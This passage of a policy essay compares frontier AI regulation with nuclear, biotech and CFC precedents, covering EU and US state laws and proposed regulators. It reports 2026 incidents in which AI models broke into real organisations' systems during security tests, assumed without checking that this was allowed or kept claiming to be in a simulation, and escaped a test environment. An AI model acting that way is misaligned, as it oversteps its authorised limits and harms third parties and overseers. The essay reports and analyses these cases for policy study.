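Better models may not explain all of the rise, because researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. In October the agents still failed to finish more than half of the shorter tasks without help. Anthropic uses a different measure and estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings behind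 the estimate.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of what agents do when nobody is watching each step. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were told to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models worked for between 10 and 34 hours in each of seven runs.

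The models responded differently to the real internet. One research model eventually worked out that its target was real and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, it usually carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and assumed, without checking, that the exercise allowed it. Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When researchers strengthened that evidence in reruns, the model continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

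Anthropic changed its interpretation of these events. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote, and it described their behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. The change is a reason for caution about both interpretations, although the second rests on many more experiments.

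There are good reasons not to exaggerate the incidents. People had instructed the models to attack something and had removed the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between copies and no goal beyond the exercise. It searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. In a simulated version of one exercise, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

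But a configuration mistake does not explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Unlike autopilots, agents can take actions that nobody designed them to take. MCAS pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down because Boeing had designed it to do so when a sensor gave a certain reading. Nobody designed Claude to enter those companies' systems, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training. The biologists of 1974 worried about organisms that would multiply by themselves, and the Morris worm did so. Each of Anthropic's incidents, however, involved one copy of a model working alone, so they are evidence of unsupervised action but not of reproduction.

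### Dual use: one model in two versions

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is available to anyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A security team needs to find the flaws in its own software, and the same skill would help an attacker. Anthropic cannot separate the defensive knowledge from the offensive, so it gives different customers different access.

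Code-breaking also shows how AI can make an existing technique easier to use. RSA, a common encryption system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. The public record for the RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits with the help of its coding agent, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 with Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

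The agents adapted existing open-source programs to run on graphics chips and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. Weis said that many organisations with large collections of such chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Most websites moved to 2048-bit keys years ago, so the immediate danger is mainly to old equipment. The records are still evidence that an agent can save skilled people a great deal of work on a task that is clearly useful to spies.

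The political scientist James Fearon argues that very advanced AI would not let one great power safely attack another that had nuclear weapons (in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). He worries more that it could help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why dual use makes AI harder to control than fission. Nuclear technology is specialized, and outsiders can observe its infrastructure. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector could tell them apart only by looking into a country's military and economic secrets. An inspector can confirm by measurement that ordinary reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, but can't measure a model's weights to learn whether its owner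 intends to defend computers or attack them. In this respect frontier AI is more like encryption, where concern about hostile use led to controls that eventually failed.

### Expert alarm and organised dissent

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but few of them controlled a leading laboratory, and no leading laboratory stopped. By contrast, biologists everywhere observed the pause that Berg's committee requested in 1974, in a letter whose signers included the inventors of the recombinant DNA technique.

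Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. But the statement contained no specific measures, so they could sign it without changing what they were doing.

Later warnings have come with stronger demands. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2025) that superhuman AI threatened upheaval "unmatched in human history" and that people were closer to building such systems than to understanding how to control them. In October 2025 his organisation published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe.

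By September 2026 the companies themselves were asking for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that progress had sped up since the summer, partly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI publicly agreed with his concern. 凤凰网's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, also describes critics' suspicion that a slowdown might protect the leaders' position, because large companies can afford to comply with strict rules while smaller rivals and open-source projects cannot. The scientists at Asilomar faced a similar charge of protecting themselves, but far more money is now involved.

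A survey gives a better idea of ordinary researchers' views than a list of signatures. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was usually 5%, and about two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Only around 15% of the researchers contacted responded, and the survey took place in 2023, before any of the incidents and most of the measurements described here.

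The dissent is organised too. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied to the pause letter within days, arguing that it dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored people AI was already harming. They wanted regulation to focus on what companies were doing at the time. In October 2023 more than a thousand people, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed a Mozilla statement in favour of open models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI's effects will arrive slowly, because organisations take decades to adopt a general technology, and that policy should concentrate on resilience.

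Some of the objections have held up better than others. In 2025 the computer scientist Matthew Guzdial dismissed recursive improvement as theoretical, a position that is harder to maintain now that METR attributes part of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption does not depend on how fast the models improve.

Experts on the earlier technologies also disagreed, but usually about narrower things.

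| Experts | What most of them accepted | What they disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists, 1945 | A bomb would work, and other countries could eventually build one | How soon, and whether to demonstrate it first |
| Biologists, 1974–75 | The hazards were unknown and justified temporary caution | How dangerous each experiment was |
| Ozone scientists, 1987 | Chlorine from CFCs can destroy ozone, and the gases last for decades | What was causing the Antarctic hole |
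| AI researchers, 2026 | Models sometimes behave in ways their makers did not intend | Whether this could become catastrophic, how soon, and whether to slow down |

AI researchers lack the shared beliefs that united the expert networks Peter Haas described. They have no mechanism that both sides accept and can measure in a laboratory, as ozone scientists had with the catalytic cycle, and they do not agree on a policy. Expert alarm about frontier AI is at least as prominent as alarm about CFCs was in 1974, but the experts agree much less than ozone scientists did in 1987. The people raising the alarm do have the access to government that Haas thought important, because they run companies whose technology governments want.

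### Chips as a control point

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this makes computing power unusually practical to regulate. Officials can detect large data centres, count their chips and deny chips to particular buyers, but they cannot control ideas or computer files in these ways.

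Chips have two main weaknesses as a control point. First, an inspector can count chips without learning what they are computing, and the same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. Second, as training becomes more efficient, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this second effect. They trained small models using different combinations of publicly known training methods and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on fairly easy questions. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a result that needed 44 chips in 2019 would need one in 2025, which is nearly a halving every year. Their largest runs used less than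 a millionth of the computing that a frontier model needs, so the factor for large models could be quite different.

Efficiency may also matter more now than it did then. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency gains, more than extra computing, account for a very large part of the recent acceleration. A limit on chips set at a sensible level this year could be far too loose two years later.

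Published models further weaken control through chips, because anyone who downloads one skips the expensive training and needs only enough chips to run it. Developers can also train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Chips therefore give governments the most control over the newest abilities and less over those abilities as they age and become easier to reproduce, whereas plutonium does not become easier to make nearly as quickly.

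### Few developers and no substitute

Only a few companies build frontier models. Similarly, only five American companies produced CFCs, and that small number helped make the Montreal Protocol practical. But the leading AI companies are closely matched. Gemini 4 Argon put Google back among the top three laboratories, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. Companies this close have little reason to hold back alone, since a rival could take their customers within weeks. Developers who publish their models' weights, especially in China, add to the number of producers.

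Consumers could switch from CFC sprays to roll-on deodorant, but frontier models have no substitute for most jobs. Narrower systems can replace them for a few, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. CFCs were also a minor business for DuPont, whereas selling AI is nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business.

The nearest thing to a substitute is a safeguarded version of the same model. In this respect Fable is a little like the weakened bacteria that Sydney Brenner promoted at Asilomar, which let most experiments continue. But biologists could test how often a weakened strain survived and set a numerical limit, while nobody can yet state a comparable figure for a model's safeguards.

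### State interest

The United States and China both treat AI as a matter of national security. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues expect the rivalry between the two countries to intensify, but disagree about the consequences. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks racing already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the damage will grow as models become more capable.

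Karl Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do. Even if a disarming first strike with AI is technically impossible, a government might attack first if it feared that a rival was close to being able to launch one. The American and Soviet governments also acted on beliefs in 1946, when both refused to give up an advantage whose size neither knew.

States therefore have much the same interest in frontier AI as they had in fission. The important difference is that the American government owned the plutonium plants in 1946, whereas private companies own the frontier models and most of the computers that train them. A government that wanted state control would have to take it from firms with a great deal to lose.

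### Whether anything has worked as a focusing event

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was sudden enough for a focusing event in Birkland's sense, and it made millions of people think about AI at the same time. The pause letter followed only four months later. But ChatGPT was a popular product, and most people who tried it saw no disaster.

The incidents of 2026 were harmful, but nobody died, the public had no pictures of wreckage, and the incidents became known slowly and through the companies. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and announced its first three cases on 30 July (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It did not find a fourth case, from January, until August. Scientists found the ozone hole in a similar way, in their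 own records.

Some observers doubted that the events were alarming at all. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, technology analysts discussed whether the announcement was a real worry or marketing. One joked that Anthropic was boasting about three break-ins. Another thought it unclear whether the models were escaping on their own, because people had prompted them. The analysts still expected regulation to follow.

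The incidents had a clearer effect inside the industry. Anthropic cited the difficulty of predicting such behaviour as a reason to slow frontier development, changed how it monitors and isolates its models, and signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. Similarly, after the Morris worm, the people who ran the affected computers did most of the repair work. The 2026 incidents were a stronger focusing event for governments than the worm in that the victims had not agreed to take part in anything, but a weaker one in scale, since the worm disrupted a tenth of the internet.

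### Scores for frontier AI

Unlike the historical scores, these describe the evidence at the end of 2026, because rule-makers have not settled their view of frontier AI. Question marks again show which scores are doubtful.

| | Frontier AI (2026) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Yes? | Nobody can recall published weights, but developers can withdraw hosted models |
| Speed | Yes | Models improve faster than legislatures act, whether or not progress is accelerating |
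| Autonomy | Yes | Agents work for hours and take steps nobody chose, but the incidents did not involve self-reproduction |
| Dual use | Yes | The same model serves defenders and attackers |
| Expert alarm | Yes | Prominent researchers and company heads have warned of catastrophe, against organised dissent |
| *Control point* | Yes? | Few companies make advanced chips, but cheaper training and published weights weaken the control |
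| *Few producers or ready substitutes* | Yes? | A few companies lead, but others publish their models and no substitute exists |
| *State security interest* | Yes | The United States and China see AI as part of their rivalry |
| *Focusing event* | Partly | Models entered real systems, but the companies found out first and nobody died |

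## The rules frontier AI has and the dispute over special treatment

A company in the United States or the European Union can release a frontier model without a licence, but the EU and California now enforce special rules for the most capable models in addition to general law. New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law. China screens chatbots, mainly for forbidden political content, before companies can offer them to the public.

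### Europe's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would exceed that threshold in about three days.

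The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the weights against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the market. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but left the timetable for these duties unchanged.

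### Three American states

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Center Forward (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law targets "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

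New York's legislature passed a bill, the RAISE Act, that went further than California's SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, describes how the bill would have barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds third-party audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

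*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three laws and finds that they share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The three laws meet the three tests for a bespoke regime far less fully than Europe's rules do.

| Law | Its own body | Control over who may make or release a model | Departure from ordinary liability or product law |
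|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, the Commission's AI Office | Not in advance, but the Commission can withdraw a model | Yes, through added safety duties, though liability is unchanged |
| California | No, the state's emergency office takes reports and the attorney general enforces | No | Slight, through disclosure duties with fines |
| New York | Yes, an office inside the state's financial regulator | No | Slight, as in California |
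| Illinois | Private auditors | No | Slight, as in California |

Much of the resemblance between the laws comes from copying, since New York rewrote its law to match California's. But the resemblance could also suggest that the technology itself calls for such rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus, in the United States and abroad, on published safety frameworks. Independent convergence would count against Jones's view that each country constructs its own version of a technology.

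### California's law beside a reactor licence

A company that wants to release a new frontier model in California has to deal with the government at several stages, and so does a company that wants to run a new power reactor.

| Stage | Large AI developer in California | Reactor operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before building | Writes and publishes its own safety framework | Submits its design and site to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and waits for permission |
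| Before use | Publishes a report on the model and its risks by the day of release | Needs a licence to operate, and the public can ask for a hearing |
| Changing the safety rules | Publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days | Needs NRC approval to change the conditions of the licence |
| During operation | Sends the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Works with NRC inspectors stationed at the plant |
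| When something goes wrong | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Notifies the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines, and possible loss of the licence |

California requires an AI developer to publish a framework describing what it is doing and to follow it, but the state cannot reject a framework for having weak precautions. A nuclear reactor operator, by contrast, has to convince an official before it can start.

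California's reporting duty is narrow. The state's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers events that cause death or injury, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. When Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the company probably had no duty under California's law to report the incidents. The public learned of them because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

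The law's defenders see disclosure as a first step. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma, which is close to Collingridge's dilemma of control, by making companies produce the evidence that later rules would need. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that the law mostly codifies what the major companies already say they do, which stops a rival from gaining an advantage by doing less. ARI objects that the law is hard to update. A state agency must report each year on whether the law's text is out of date, but the legislature has to act on the report, whereas an agency with the power to set standards could change them without waiting.

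### Agreements and old powers in Washington

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, and the White House has tried to discourage the states from passing their own. In December 2025 it threatened, by executive order, to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, dropped or narrowed legislation, but the three frontier laws went ahead.

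The administration prefers voluntary arrangements. In August 2026 it finalised a framework for testing frontier models, but had still not released it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 29 September it announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the task force in charge, which also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

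The accord is nonbinding, but on 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also lists January dates for control standards and reviews by company boards.

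The government has also ordered a developer to restrict access to its models. On 12 June the commerce secretary wrote to Anthropic that its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were now under export controls, and that it had to bar all foreign nationals from them, wherever they were. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026) called this "a bad idea applied badly". Export control powers were decades old, and an earlier administration had used them on encryption. Anthropic released the successor model, Fable 5.2, to the general public in November, so the June letter did not lead to a lasting ban on the product line. But the letter shows that Washington can restrict a model quickly without an AI law, and without the hearings or published standards such a law might require.

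Two other actions rely on general law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in October 2026. The FTC's authority covers unfair and deceptive practices in almost any industry. In November, according to Claims Journal, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's law on unfair business practices. Courts also apply that law to misleading advertisements. The nonprofits want the court to take the drastic step of blocking further development of the most advanced models.

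Companies have restrained themselves a little. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The biologists' pause of 1974 affected its field more because every laboratory observed it.

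### Proposals for a regulator

In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later companies would have to do so to release a model in the United States. The scheme would then pass the second test for a bespoke regime. The White House was reviewing a similar plan within days.

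CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the form reasonable but identifies five unsolved problems:

- Independence: companies would pay for their own evaluation, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.
- National security: the body would hold secrets that FINRA never has to handle, and foreign spies would want them.
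- Legitimacy: allies may not accept standards from an American body that the industry funds, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- Access and talent: evaluators currently see what each company lets them see, and most people able to do the tests work for the companies.
- Measurement: nobody has a settled method for assessing a frontier model, and a certificate can go out of date when the system changes.

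The article's first remedy is to keep industry money away from whoever writes the standards. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment instead.

Cass Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) proposes a five-member public agency with power to investigate, demand reports, make rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Its rules would generally have to take costs and benefits into account. Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president but doubts that the Supreme Court would allow it. He writes only "This is not clear" about whether it should license models, which is the question that most separates a strict regime from a mild one.

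In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for governing frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

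An unsigned policy paper from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows most openly from the rules for earlier technologies. It proposes three measures. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards with required safeguards at each level, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Contractors selling AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to test it independently and disclose known risks, and could be liable for harm if they knowingly hid serious risks.

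The paper argues that the United States does not let companies decide for themselves how to handle nuclear material or deadly pathogens. But the pathogen controls it takes as a model have been partly voluntary. The NIH's 1976 rules on recombinant DNA did not bind companies, and the biosafety levels are official guidance, which becomes compulsory for a laboratory through its funding or other rules.

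Three bills before Congress would put such ideas into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | Power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards |
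| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Approval required before any release |
| SAFE | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, power to block a model, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

MONITOR is a licensing system, though Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a clear departure from ordinary liability law. SAFE would meet all three tests for a bespoke regime and is the only one of the bills with a Republican sponsor, but most of it would not take effect until 18 months after passage, a long time given how fast AI is developing.

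### The case for ordinary law

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences belong mostly where people use AI, and that institutions that already guard against fraud, hackers and unsafe machinery should get stronger. Safeguards in a model can't distinguish a shop's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but the email provider can see that the same message went to a million people from a new address. This argument would hold even if models keep improving quickly. Hospitals and banks already answer to regulators who understand their work.

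Narayanan and Kapoor also think that limiting who can build powerful models may do harm. Limits are hard to enforce once many groups can train a model, so a government would need increasingly intrusive controls. If the limits worked, a few companies would supply everyone, and one flaw could affect every customer at once. The two do favour rules that produce evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong.

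Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute argues along similar lines. AI is already in use across the economy, so managing the risks in each industry matters as much as managing them at the developer (Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*). She had earlier told AI leaders who wanted governments to order a slowdown to restrain themselves first, in Howell (2026), *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*

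A company whose software attacks a stranger's computer has a familiar security problem, even if the break-ins of 2026 may look like a new kind of danger. McKinney and Python (2026) point out in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that good practice for preventing such breaches is long established. Isolating a test network is old advice, but a mistake in the network's settings let Claude reach the outside world.

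*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the case from history. New technologies repeatedly cause wonder, then fear, then legislation, and the article argues that the resulting special rules are brittle and protect established firms. General principles of contract, property and injury are older than any of these technologies, and judges have adapted them to each one, dispute by dispute.

Special rules also need a definition of what they cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. A fixed computing threshold can lead to both mistakes, because ordinary models will cross it as companies buy more chips, and dangerous abilities will fall below it as training becomes more efficient. At the rate Patel and Han measured in small models,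 an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, California's threshold, would take 10²⁵, Europe's threshold, in a little under four years.

Ben Lorica, a technology writer who considers the chance of an AI catastrophe fairly low, sees the same problem in proposals to ban recursive self-improvement. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that anyone could say what a ban prohibited unless it had an enforceable definition of self-improvement. For example, it is unclear whether an engineer's use of a coding agent to speed up training would count.

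The last objection is that rules meant to restrain large developers entrench them instead, because start-ups are less able to afford compliance. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot promise to monitor every user or recall the model, so a law requiring either would in practice forbid its business.

The companies' proposals give this objection some support. In June OpenAI proposed writing the main state laws into federal law and barring the states from regulating further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). That would fix the rules at a level OpenAI had said it could accept, just as other states were considering stricter ones. Google's chief AI executive proposed the FINRA model. The theory that powerful firms shape their own regulation predicts this behaviour, although a company that sincerely feared its product might make the same proposals.

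### Replies to the sceptics

Sector regulators work well when a technology is used in a sector they oversee. Aviation authorities could handle autopilots because nobody could install one without their approval. But when a model breaks into an outside company during a test at its developer's office, no hospital, bank or airline has yet used it, so no sector regulator is responsible. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this kind of gap in Britain. The missing powers it identifies include a legal right to examine models, controls on training and internal use, and the power to stop a developer.

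The same committee wants stronger safeguards for publishing model weights, which it calls "irreversible release". Courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and by then the copies could not be recalled. Courts can order compensation for a lost job or a damaged car, but general compensation law gives much less protection against a harm large enough to bankrupt whoever caused it. Congress accepted this reasoning for nuclear reactors in 1957, when it capped the industry's liability and added public money.

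General law may also have trouble assigning blame. Calo worried that a victim of a robot's unforeseeable behaviour might have nobody to sue, and this applies directly to AI agents that take steps no designer chose. The SAFE bill's liability clause addresses that problem. A court might hold someone liable even without the clause, since Anthropic and its rivals have now published enough about such incidents to make the next one foreseeable.

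Supporters of binding rules also doubt that voluntary ones will last. More than a dozen organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI (2026)). The signers ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They asked for standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further.

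To limit entrenchment, legislators can exempt small firms, as California does with its revenue threshold. A start-up with $50 million in revenue avoids the heaviest duties even if it trains a very large model. But a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large company's. The exemption also does little for large companies that publish weights, so this part of the objection still holds.

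The two sides differ less on specific measures than their slogans suggest. Lorica prefers to rely on existing law for each industry, but he supports independent access to companies' internal models, reports of serious incidents and concrete security requirements for training. He would model testing on Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail, rather than on the credit-rating agencies. Together, these measures are stricter than California's law. He resists broader measures, namely bans he cannot define and long compulsory delays.

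### The nuclear comparison

Many arguments for special treatment start by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The researcher Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use the nuclear analogy for AI, and argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two things are not closely similar.

Nobody can measure a model's dangerousness the way an inspector weighs plutonium, but the comparison is useful because it raises the question of what an AI inspector could count. One answer is chips. The comparison with FINRA in the Council on Foreign Relations article is most informative where it fails. An AI examiner might have to protect findings that would help a foreign army, which a financial examiner never has to do.

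Similarity does matter when someone uses an analogy as evidence that a rule will work, as the unsigned November framework does with the nuclear comparison. Officials can sort nuclear facilities into hazard categories largely by how much radioactive material each one holds. To sort AI models the same way, they would need a measurement that tracks danger as well as the amount of radioactive material does. Computing power is the usual candidate, but it is a poor one for the same reasons that legal thresholds go out of date. The scale for recombinant DNA was also guesswork at first, but it let research continue while biologists learned more, so a rough scale for AI might be worth having if officials revised it often.

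### Facts about AI and readings of history

Better evidence about AI would reduce some of the disagreement. Licensing makes sense only if tests before release can find dangerous abilities, and researchers can study how often current tests miss them. Howell's emphasis on industries looks right if most serious harm comes from what customers do with models, but sector rules will miss much of the harm if it comes from training and internal use. A complete record of incidents would help settle this, so both sceptics and supporters have reason to want a broader reporting duty than California's. The value of restricting American companies also depends on how far the best downloadable models remain behind theirs.

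Other disputes are about the past. Critics of licensing often say that the NRC destroyed the nuclear power industry, but its record better supports the claim that licensing added cost and delay. *Law Proofing the Future* depends on general law having coped well on its own. Leaded petrol is evidence against that view, because ordinary law left it on sale for half a century after the first warnings. The opposite view has trouble with Section 230, a special rule that Congress made in 1996 and has struggled to revise since.

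The dispute over state AI laws is partly about history. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute also wants a single federal statute, and argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that American experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly and self-defeating.

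Biotechnology is a counterexample, since the local rules that Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted for recombinant DNA did not drive companies away. But a laboratory there had to follow only one city's rules, while an AI company sells the same model in all fifty states, so conflicting rules could cost it more.
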